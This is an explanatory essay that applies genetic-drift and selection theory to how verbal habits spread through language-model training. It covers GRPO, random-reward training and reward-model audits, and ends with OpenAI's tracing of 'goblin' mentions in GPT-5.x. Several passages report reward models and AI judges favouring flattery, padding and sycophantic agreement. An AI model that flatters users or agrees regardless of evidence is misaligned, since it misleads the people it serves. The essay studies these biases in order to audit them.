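If each round has 1,000 outputs and a habit found in 1 per cent of them has an advantage of 1 per cent, the habit's chance of taking over is about 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if it were neutral. The table gives the chance for other values of N × s. Every row assumes a starting frequency of 1 per cent, so the neutral chance is always 1 per cent.

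| N × s | Example | If training favours the variant | If training disfavours it equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | N = 100, s = 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | N = 100, s = 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | N = 1,000, s = 1% | 18% | less than one in a billion |
| 100 | N = 10,000, s = 1% | 86% | practically zero |

A favoured habit can easily fail, and disappears about four times in five even when N × s is 10. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) puts a single-copy variant's chance of taking over at about 2s in the limit of large populations, so an advantage of 1 per cent gives it only a 2 per cent chance. A slightly favoured variant is most likely to disappear in the first generation, when its chance of doing so is 37 per cent.

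A habit's takeover does not prove that it was favoured either. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the favoured habit is 18 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. But a model has thousands of verbal habits, and if neutral ones outnumber those with such an advantage by 18 to one, half of the habits that take over will be neutral. People who study only the habits that became conspicuous will not see how many others failed to spread.

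Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random between generations. In fine-tuning, developers often change graders or reward models between rounds, so a phrase may gain in one round and lose in the next. If the variance of s is V, a new favourable variant's chance of taking over falls from about 2s to about 2s − V, as long as the fluctuations are small. When they are large, a favourable variant can be unlikely to take over even in an enormous population. In Kimura's example, the average advantage is a tenth of V, and a variant that starts at 1 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of taking over. More training examples would reduce the sampling noise, but not the variation caused by changing graders.

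### Nearly neutral variants

The first row of the table shows that selection can exist and make almost no difference. Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta built the nearly neutral theory on this point in 1973. If all substitutions were strictly neutral, they would accumulate at a steady rate per generation, and species with short generations would change faster per year. Non-coding DNA shows this pattern, but proteins evolve at roughly the same rate per year in species with long and short generations.

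Ohta proposed that many changes to proteins are slightly harmful. Large animals have long generations, but they also tend to have small populations, in which selection often fails to remove such changes. More of them therefore become fixed in each generation, which offsets the smaller number of generations per year. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* gives rough boundaries for the theory. Selection determines a variant's fate when |N × s| is far above 10, and the variant behaves as if neutral when |N × s| is far below 1. In between, both selection and chance affect the outcome.

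Whether a trait behaves neutrally therefore depends on population size as well as s. Suppose a filter keeps answers with goblins 0.5 per cent less often than other answers. In a population of 100, a goblin habit that starts at 1 per cent still has a 0.6 per cent chance of taking over, more than half the 1 per cent chance it would have if it were neutral. In a population of 10,000, it has almost no chance. An audit that finds a slight penalty for a habit can therefore rule out drift only if the population was large. In a population of 100,000, an advantage of only 0.1 per cent makes N × s equal to 100, so a bias too small for most audits to detect could decide the outcome.

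An advantage of 1 per cent raises a habit with a frequency of 2 per cent by only 0.02 percentage points per round, which is less than the 0.04 points of noise even with 100,000 examples. Over a short series of rounds, the effect of selection grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with its square root. After ten rounds, selection has contributed 0.2 points and chance typically 0.14. Most model lineages are too short for weak selection to stand out from the noise.

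### Why the effective size may be small

All of these formulas need a value for N, and the number of training examples is often the wrong one. Geneticists use the effective population size, the size of an ideal Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, extend the idea to habits that people learn from one another, which resemble a model's habits more closely than genes do. For a population of constant size N, they give

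effective size = (N − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance in how many copies each individual leaves. Under ordinary random sampling σ² is about 1, so the effective size is close to N.

Duplication can greatly raise the variance in copies per answer. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers, keeps ten at random and copies each of them 100 times. The average is still one copy per original answer, but the variance is 99, and the effective size is 999/99, or about ten. Effective size also falls in any data set where a few examples supply most of the training text. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) attributes most reductions in effective size in wildlife populations to unequal numbers of offspring.

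Shared prompts have a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 training answers come from 200 randomly chosen prompts, with 50 answers to each, and either all or none of the answers to a given prompt mention goblins. The data set then contains only 200 independent draws, and a habit found in 2 per cent of answers typically shifts by one percentage point per round, instead of the 0.14 points that 10,000 independent answers would give. Answers to the same prompt are usually only partly alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the effective size is 10,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 930. The correlation, and therefore the effective size, differs from trait to trait. A habit that appears only in stories may depend on a handful of prompts, while a favourite conjunction could appear in answers to any prompt.

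A single small generation can undo the effect of many large ones. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that fell to ten individuals once, ten generations ago. Its effective size is only about 92, so it drifts more than a stable population of 500 would. The nearest equivalent in a model lineage is developers picking one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a few candidates and discarding the rest.

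A team might have five candidate checkpoints that mention goblins in 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 per cent of answers, and pick the one with the best coding score. If coding scores are unrelated to goblin mentions, the expected rate is still the average, 2 per cent, but the standard deviation is 1.1 points. Training on only 163 independent examples would produce the same deviation. Each checkpoint may have learned from 100,000 examples, which would produce a deviation of just 0.04 points, so nearly all of the random variation would still come from the choice of checkpoint. If the more playful checkpoints also tended to write better code, the habit would be hitchhiking, and its expected rate would rise.

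Chance may therefore matter more between releases than between responses, but its effect is still limited. Over ten releases like the one in the example, drift would typically move the habit by about 3.5 percentage points. A neutral variant that starts as a single copy and eventually takes over needs about 2N generations on average, or more than 300 releases for an effective size of 163. Drift could explain a verbal tic that varies between 1 and 6 per cent, but it would not plausibly carry the tic from 2 per cent to nearly every answer in ten releases unless the candidates differed far more than these five.

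Developers can estimate the effective size directly by repeating the training with different random seeds. Dividing p(1 − p) by the variance of the trait's frequency across the replicates gives the number of independent draws that would produce the same scatter. Geneticists have done the equivalent with more than 100 replicate populations of 16 fruit flies each, and found that a neutral variant fluctuated as much as it would have in ideal populations of 11.5 flies.

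### Selected and unselected parts of self-copying models

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, put selected and unselected material side by side in tiny language models that reproduce through text. Each model writes out a program together with some other content, and running the program trains a new model to write the same text. Errors in the writing are mutations that later models inherit. Hintze followed three single lineages. At each step a few offspring competed, and the fittest one replaced the parent, even if the parent was fitter.

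In one lineage, fitness was the score of a controller, a string of 64 letters that steers an agent in a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The controller started out no better than a random one and played perfectly by step 107. In another lineage, the text included 100 facts in question-and-answer form, and fitness did not depend on whether the model could answer them. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated. One question, for example, now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" The model still answered 84 of the questions, so the changes to at least ten lines did no damage to the answer, much like silent mutations in DNA.

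The lineage with the facts comes close to pure drift. Of the 601 offspring that Hintze tested in it, only one developed into a different model, so the differences in fitness were almost all noise and the choice of survivor was effectively random. With one survivor per step, the lineage is a population of one, so any error the survivor carries is fixed immediately. Neutral changes should then accumulate at the rate of copying errors, the u of Kimura's theory. Twenty-six changed lines in 300 steps correspond to a rate of about 0.1 per cent per line per step. If the facts were neutral, the facts in the discarded offspring should have had errors at the same rate. The figure applies to these miniature models, which memorise a single text, and can't be applied to a commercial chatbot.

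The remaining lineage contained an abridged short story that the program copied but never used. Hintze counts the story among the material that drifted, and small changes such as "answer" becoming "answe" are consistent with drift. But two deletions also cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, so every later copy took less computation, and fitness in this lineage was the square of the share of viable offspring divided by the computation used. Selection could therefore have favoured the deletions, even though the fitness measure did not refer to the story. A verbal habit could spread in the same way if it shortened answers and the training penalised length.

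Hintze also evolved full populations of 100 models that copied and mutated their own weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because their models stopped mutating. In all twelve, nearly every working model had the same two extra characters in the line of code that mutates the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. Drift is unlikely to have produced the same change twelve times. Models with the change had an advantage because none of their offspring carried a fatal mutation. That advantage may not explain why the same two characters appeared each time, since all the populations descended from one ancestor and may have been prone to the same errors.

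## When equally rewarded behaviours compete in reinforcement learning

The drift formulas assume that a model reproduces the mix of variants in its training text. Reinforcement learning instead raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its score. The usual algorithms can widen the lead of the more common of two phrasings even when both always earn the same score, so equal scores do not guarantee neutrality.

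### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024, and developers now often use it to train models on mathematics and code. Each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
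3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for a correct answer's advantage as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers. In a group of 16, a correct answer has an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one, but only 1 if eight are correct.

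The advantage applies to every token in the answer. Wang and colleagues worry that lucky guesses receive the same credit as sound reasoning. A stray metaphor in a correct answer also receives that credit. If a goblin metaphor appears in the only correct answer out of 16, the update raises that answer's probability almost four times as strongly as it would if half the answers were correct.

### What happens when the reward carries no information

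Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what these updates do on average. They sort the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring types and follow the probability of each. The result resembles replicator dynamics, a standard model of natural selection in which a type grows if its fitness is above average:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − average fitness)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i and fᵢ is its fitness. In GRPO, the type's advantage relative to the average, multiplied by its probability, takes the place of fitness. Two types with the same advantage therefore differ in fitness if one is more common. In ordinary replicator dynamics, their ratio would stay the same.

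Rad and colleagues also allow for a checker that makes mistakes. They define J as the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A test suite that passes 90 per cent of correct programs and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. If there is only one type of correct answer and one type of wrong answer, and p is the probability of a wrong one, then

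rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the average change is zero.

A reward with J = 0 leaves only drift, which comes from the noise of sampling a small group of answers. If a variant has probability p, its share in a group of G answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/G, the same as in Wright–Fisher sampling. With a probability of 20 per cent and a group of eight, the share is typically off by 14 percentage points, although the learning rate keeps each update to the model small.

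These models resemble Wright–Fisher less closely when an answer is rare. They give each answer a score and convert the scores into probabilities, and the same change in score moves a rare answer's probability much less than a common one's. A rare answer's probability should therefore fluctuate less than the Wright–Fisher formula predicts, and it never reaches exactly zero.

Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly flipped the checker's results at chosen rates, ran each setting with five seeds and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of those 594 problems on the first attempt.

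| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

When a coin toss determined the reward, training left the average almost unchanged, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that separate runs will drift apart, which an average over five runs can't show. The software may also have contributed to the collapse at −0.1, because it gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, which would have lowered the true J. The experiment measured correctness in one model and one programming language, and did not track stylistic habits.

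### Why the more common of two correct answers gains

Most training rewards do carry information, and then two equally correct answers no longer drift. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show this for two correct answers with probabilities π₁ and π₂. In a group of K samples, the first answer appears Kπ₁ times on average. Each appearance raises its score by η × A⁺, where A⁺ is the advantage that all correct answers share, so its score rises by ηA⁺Kπ₁ on average. The second answer's score rises by ηA⁺Kπ₂. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, which gives

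expected change in ln(π₁/π₂) = ηA⁺K(π₁ − π₂)

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40 per cent of the time, another 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. The learning rate is 0.01, and a group of ten samples contains six correct answers and four wrong ones, so A⁺ is the square root of 4/6, or 0.82. The log-ratio of the two correct answers' probabilities then grows by 0.01 × 0.82 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.016 per update, which takes the ratio from 2 to about 2.03. The log-ratio grows faster as the gap between the probabilities widens. If the share of correct answers stayed at 60 per cent, the two probabilities would be 54 and 6 per cent after about 55 updates. In practice that share would rise, which lowers A⁺ and slows the process.

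Under drift, the expected frequency of each answer would not change. Here the more common answer gains on average, although the checker scores both the same, so this is self-reinforcement. Chance determines which answer wins only when the two start at equal or nearly equal frequencies. At 30 per cent each, the expected change in their log-ratio is zero, and the first uneven sample gives one of them a lead. At 31 and 29 per cent, the expected change is only 0.0016 per update, while sampling noise typically moves the log-ratio by 0.02 in either direction, so chance can still reverse the order.

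Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the three correct outputs had equal starting shares, one came to dominate in each of five runs. The first did so in three runs and the others in one each. When the starting shares among correct outputs were 41, 32 and 27 per cent, the output with the largest share came to dominate in all five runs. Under pure drift, it would have had a 41 per cent chance in each run and would have dominated all five in about one of every 86 sets of five runs. The output with the largest share also came to dominate in every run when the starting shares were 57, 29 and 14 per cent.

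Rad and colleagues' equations lead to the same outcome. Among correct answers, a type grows only if its share exceeds the sum of the squares of all the shares. With shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, that sum is 34.5 per cent, so the first two types grow at first. As the largest type grows, the sum rises above the second type's share, which then starts to shrink. Among wrong answers, the most common type loses share fastest, and the shares become more equal.

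Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for the case where equally rewarded behaviours start out equally likely. They use a bandit, a standard model of choice in which each option, or arm, has a fixed reward. Several good arms have a reward of 1 and one bad arm has a reward of 0. If the learning rate is small enough and nothing holds the model near its starting point, then with probability 1 the model's chance of choosing one particular good arm approaches 100 per cent. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and a real training run may stop long before then.

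Lochab and colleagues also found signs of the effect in real language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They changed GRPO to give rarer correct solutions more weight, then measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that were absent from other correct solutions to the same problem. This fraction averaged 0.215 with the change and 0.182 with ordinary GRPO across four sets of benchmarks. The result fits their mechanism, though it doesn't show that self-reinforcement caused all the lost variety.

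Self-reinforcement is a poor explanation for the early spread of a rare habit. If a model uses a goblin metaphor in 2 per cent of its answers to some prompt and an equally good plain phrase in 58 per cent, the same formula implies that the metaphor's odds against the plain phrase fall by about 4.5 per cent with each update. A group of ten answers would also contain no goblin metaphor 82 per cent of the time. Something else has to make the habit common before self-reinforcement can spread it. But the formula uses probabilities for a particular prompt, and a habit that is rare overall may already be more common than the alternatives in playful conversations. Goblins may also have been slightly more common than gremlins and trolls when graders rewarded all of them equally.

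### When the competition stops

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. Easy prompts therefore contribute little. A model that answers correctly 95 per cent of the time will get every answer right in about two-thirds of groups of eight. When that happens, neither self-reinforcement nor drift can act through that prompt, although updates from other prompts still change the shared weights.

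Whether equally rewarded behaviours drift depends on the algorithm. REINFORCE, an older and simpler method, can raise the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its raw reward, without comparing it with a group average. In Dang and colleagues' version, the expected change in an arm's score depends on the difference between its reward and the average reward. If every arm has a reward of 1, the expected change is zero, but each update still favours the arm that the model sampled. The probabilities therefore drift under REINFORCE, whereas under GRPO equal rewards leave them unchanged.

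Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from a reference model, usually the version from the start of that round of training. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with such a penalty converges, the good arms end up in their original proportions, so two correct phrasings that started at 2 to 1 finish at 2 to 1. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a penalty combined with an uninformative reward pulls the share of wrong answers back to its level in the reference model. Random sampling can still make the share fluctuate around that level, but it no longer carries the share steadily away.

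The protection may be weaker in practice. Lochab and colleagues cite work by Gai and colleagues showing that training with a KL penalty can still amplify imbalances among correct answers. A weak penalty also leaves room for large changes. If developers use each new version as the reference for the next round, the penalty protects whatever habits the last round produced, so small shifts can add up across versions.

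### Training on random rewards

Several groups have trained language models on rewards that carry no information, and some of the results look quite unlike drift. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards don't depend on which answers are right, so a gain of that size needs another explanation.

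One proposal is that clipping, a limit on how far an update can change the probability of an answer, favours answers that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics. If the proposal is right, the algorithm and the model's existing tendencies would determine the direction of change. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. Rad and colleagues calculate that, to a first approximation, clipping does not affect the average change when updates are small.

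Evidence of data contamination changed how researchers interpreted the result. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problem this way. Qwen had apparently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining, so random rewards may have helped it to recall answers without teaching it any mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training activates stored answers at the expense of general reasoning.

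Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards gave steady gains on these, while random rewards made training unstable. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent progress on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format of the prompts. The untrained model scored far better without that format, and training largely raised its score with the format to the same level.

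But contamination doesn't explain everything. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from coin-toss rewards on synthetic problems. They compared two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, when its training data had begun to include more high-quality and task-focused text. In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When trained on answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 percentage points and the later one 4.5. When trained on answers written by the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively.

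Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In the condition with an average gain of 4.5 points, the later version started at 13.5 per cent and its best run reached 80 per cent. Chance should produce this kind of variation, and it may explain why Wu and colleagues saw instability while Mao and colleagues saw occasional large gains.

An average increase in a habit across runs doesn't by itself prove that something pushed the models towards it. To a first approximation, random rewards leave the expected score of an answer unchanged, but a rise in score adds more to a low probability than an equal fall takes away. If random updates typically multiply or divide the odds of a 2 per cent habit by 2.7, the typical run still ends near 2 per cent, but the average over many runs is about 3 per cent because a few runs end much higher. An investigator should therefore look at the whole spread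 of runs as well as their average.

The result also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a later OLMo-2 version with 32 seeds. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. They conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model already has but doesn't use reliably. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

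### From correct answers to habits of style

Nearly all of this evidence comes from toy models or from mathematics and code, and none of the experiments measured a persona. The effects could be weaker or stronger for a verbal habit than for a correct answer.

In Lochab and colleagues' model, each answer has its own score, so rewarding a correct answer does not raise the scores of wrong ones. But a habit such as mentioning goblins can appear in both correct and wrong answers, and the same weights may produce it in both. If it appears in a tenth of each, updates from the correct answers make it more common and updates from the wrong ones make it less common. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so these effects cancel on average, leaving only sampling noise. A habit that is unrelated to quality and controlled by the same weights everywhere should therefore drift. To reinforce itself, a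 habit must be more closely tied to answers that score above average.

Shared weights can also spread a habit from one kind of prompt to others. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, studies models that learn without an answer key and earn a reward for agreeing with their own majority vote. This reward favours common answers, so the process is selection. Earlier work had found such training stable with 128 problems or fewer but prone to failure with 512 or more. In extreme cases, a model collapsed to giving the same answer to every problem. Ding attributes this to parameters that affect all the answers at once, such as a preference for a format or a particular number. These receive a signal from every problem, while a parameter specific to one problem receives a signal only from that one. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small neural network, it no longer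 collapsed. A tone or persona is also shared across many prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that the same thing happens when a reward ignores how common an answer is.

Scoring also differs between mathematics, where a checker gives many exact ties, and conversation, where a reward model gives scores on a continuous scale. Standardising those scores can turn a trivial preference into a strong one. If four answers that mention goblins each score 0.701 and four that don't score 0.700, GRPO gives them advantages of almost exactly +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had been right and half wrong. In most groups, larger differences in quality would outweigh a gap of 0.001. But where the answers are otherwise equally good, a preference too small for any developer to notice could decide which phrasing training reinforces.

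## Auditing the reward and the training data

Developers can look for such preferences directly by collecting several answers to the same prompt, some with the trait and some without, and checking whether any part of training treated the two groups differently. A reward model may have scored one group higher, human graders may have chosen it more often, or a filter may have kept more of it. This test is worth running first because it needs no retraining and a clear preference narrows the search.

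### The selection differential

In animal breeding, the selection differential is a trait's average among the animals chosen for breeding minus its average in the whole herd. For a verbal habit, it is the percentage of the responses kept in training that contain the habit minus the percentage of all responses that do. In the worked example of the Price equation, filtering raised the share of responses containing goblins from 20 to 23.1 per cent, a selection differential of 3.1 percentage points.

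Reinforcement learning doesn't keep or discard responses, so the equivalent has to come from their scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it for training that maximises a reward while a KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard training pushes. The change in a habit's frequency is then the covariance between the habit and this multiplier, divided by the multiplier's average. When β is small, it is approximately

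β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

where p is the starting frequency. If β is 1 and goblins appear in 2 per cent of answers, a reward gap of 0.1 raises their frequency by about 0.2 percentage points. That corresponds to a selection coefficient of about 10 per cent.

The average reward for answers with a trait and the average for answers without it must come from answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to a playful question 0.9 and every answer to a technical one 0.5, whether or not it mentions a goblin. If goblins appear in 10 per cent of the playful answers and 1 per cent of the technical ones, and the two kinds of question are equally common, answers with goblins average 0.86 and the rest 0.69. This gap of 0.17 comes entirely from the difference in reward between the two kinds of question. GRPO compares answers only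 within a prompt, so the gap would have no effect on training.

### One figure for each reward and setting

Different groups can have opposite preferences about the same habit. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) found that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators of two other preference datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, dislike them. An average over all three could be near zero and hide both preferences.

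The features favoured also depend on the type of prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, tested a leading open reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, on seven kinds of formatting. On 512 varied prompts it favoured only bold type, but on 64 requests for how-to guides it also strongly favoured lists. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar difference between subsets of RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers. In the mathematics subset, a didactic opening distinguished preferred answers more than correctness did, while in the factuality subset the distinguishing feature was headings.

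Reward models also disagree with one another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five of them short and padded versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model favoured the padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised it so much that they often preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The models' scores also depended on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. A reward could therefore favour a whole manner of writing without strongly favouring any one phrase in it.

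For this reason, *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, measures separately for each dataset how strongly the scores depend on features such as length and confidence. An audit of a lineage needs the same separate measurements, and should weight each one by how much training used that reward in that setting.

Many training runs add several rewards together, which can hide rewards that cancel each other out. If a reward for playfulness adds 0.3 to the score of goblin answers and a reward for plain language subtracts 0.3, the combined effect is neutral. But goblin answers still have an advantage in any setting that uses only the playfulness reward. Developers who record each reward separately can calculate a selection differential for each one.

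Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built a reward with five terms to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. The first term compares an answer written under pressure, such as a user's claim to be an expert, with the model's answer to the same question without the pressure. The others measure whether the answer follows the evidence supplied, adopts the position that the evidence supports, avoids empty agreement, and is factually correct. When they removed terms in turn, they found that each controlled a different aspect of the behaviour. They designed the terms for training, but an auditor could use the same breakdown to see which part of a reward favoured sycophancy.

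Models that stand in for human graders can also have different preferences from them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from a dataset used to train Skywork reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4 per cent. In a separate test on edited answers, three commercial language models acting as judges picked the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. If developers had used those judges to filter training data, an audit of human votes would have missed the judges' preference for flattery.

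### Isolating the trait by rewriting

If answers that mention goblins score higher than other answers to the same prompt, there is selection of goblins in Sober's sense, but not necessarily selection for them, because those answers may also be longer, warmer or more helpful. To test whether the goblins themselves raise the score, an auditor can have a language model remove the goblin from an answer without changing anything else, and then score both versions.

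A language model asked to change one trait in a text usually changes other things too. It corrects spelling, smooths the grammar and adjusts the tone, and a reward model may respond to any of these changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting the text twice, first to remove the trait and then to put it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because both have had the same tidying.

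They tested the method on film reviews by measuring whether starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. A rewrite that removed the opening vowel also corrected the errors, and scored −5.6. When a second rewrite restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would have suggested that the vowel lowered the score by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the effect measured with two rewrites stayed near zero, however many errors they added. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

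The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of stray changes whether it adds or removes the trait, and that the reward model's response to those changes doesn't depend on the trait. Goblins could break the first assumption, since removing one may mean deleting three words, while adding one may mean inventing a joke. The auditor also learns more by removing goblins from the model's real answers than by adding them to unrelated ones, such as tax advice, because training scored the goblins that the model itself wrote.

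Wang and colleagues use a single round of rewriting, but with three rewriter models from different companies, so that the unintended changes are less likely to match. They also automate the search for traits to test. A language model proposes features, the reward model scores answers with and without each one, and the search then varies the most promising features over further rounds. In answers about politics, the search started with spelling mistakes, which lowered Skywork-V2-8B's scores, and ended with triple spaces between words, which raised them and which few auditors would have thought to test.

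A search over many features will turn up some by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their 17 final candidates on new prompts, and only ten passed. A feature passed if the reward model clearly favoured it and a separate AI judge clearly disliked it. A developer tracing a habit's origin should drop the second condition, because a reward can spread a habit that the judge also likes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a similar search on another reward model and found likely preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language.

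### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's investigation began in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

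A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, called for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5).

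OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the concentration alone didn't show that training had rewarded goblins, because the prompt asked for playful language and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games.

The company then audited the rewards by using Codex to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

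That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain why the model mentioned goblins without the prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the rate doubled from 8 to 16 per cent with the prompt, it would have roughly doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent without it. Shared weights could produce this pattern, because adding the same amount to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor with or without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

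The reward made mentions of goblins more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs were later used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which gave the habit a second way to spread. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without the Nerdy prompt. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*,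 to "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

The reward behind the goblin references that people saw in Codex had been used to train a different personality, and some of the references came from training examples written by an earlier model. An audit of GPT-5.5's coding rewards alone could have missed both sources. An auditor also has to trace the earlier models and training sets, and find out which model wrote each set, what instructions it was given, and how the developers chose which examples to keep.

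Two datasets in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) show why an audit should cover the instructions used to generate training data as well as the filter. For the first, a small model answered ordinary questions under a Nerdy-style prompt that told it always to include a goblin, and the researchers kept only the answers that did. For the second, the model solved mathematics problems under an instruction to use fewer than 100 tokens, and the researchers kept only correct solutions. An auditor who examined only the filters would find the preference for goblins at once, but could miss the instruction that made the solutions short, because the second filter checks only correctness.

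### What the published account leaves out

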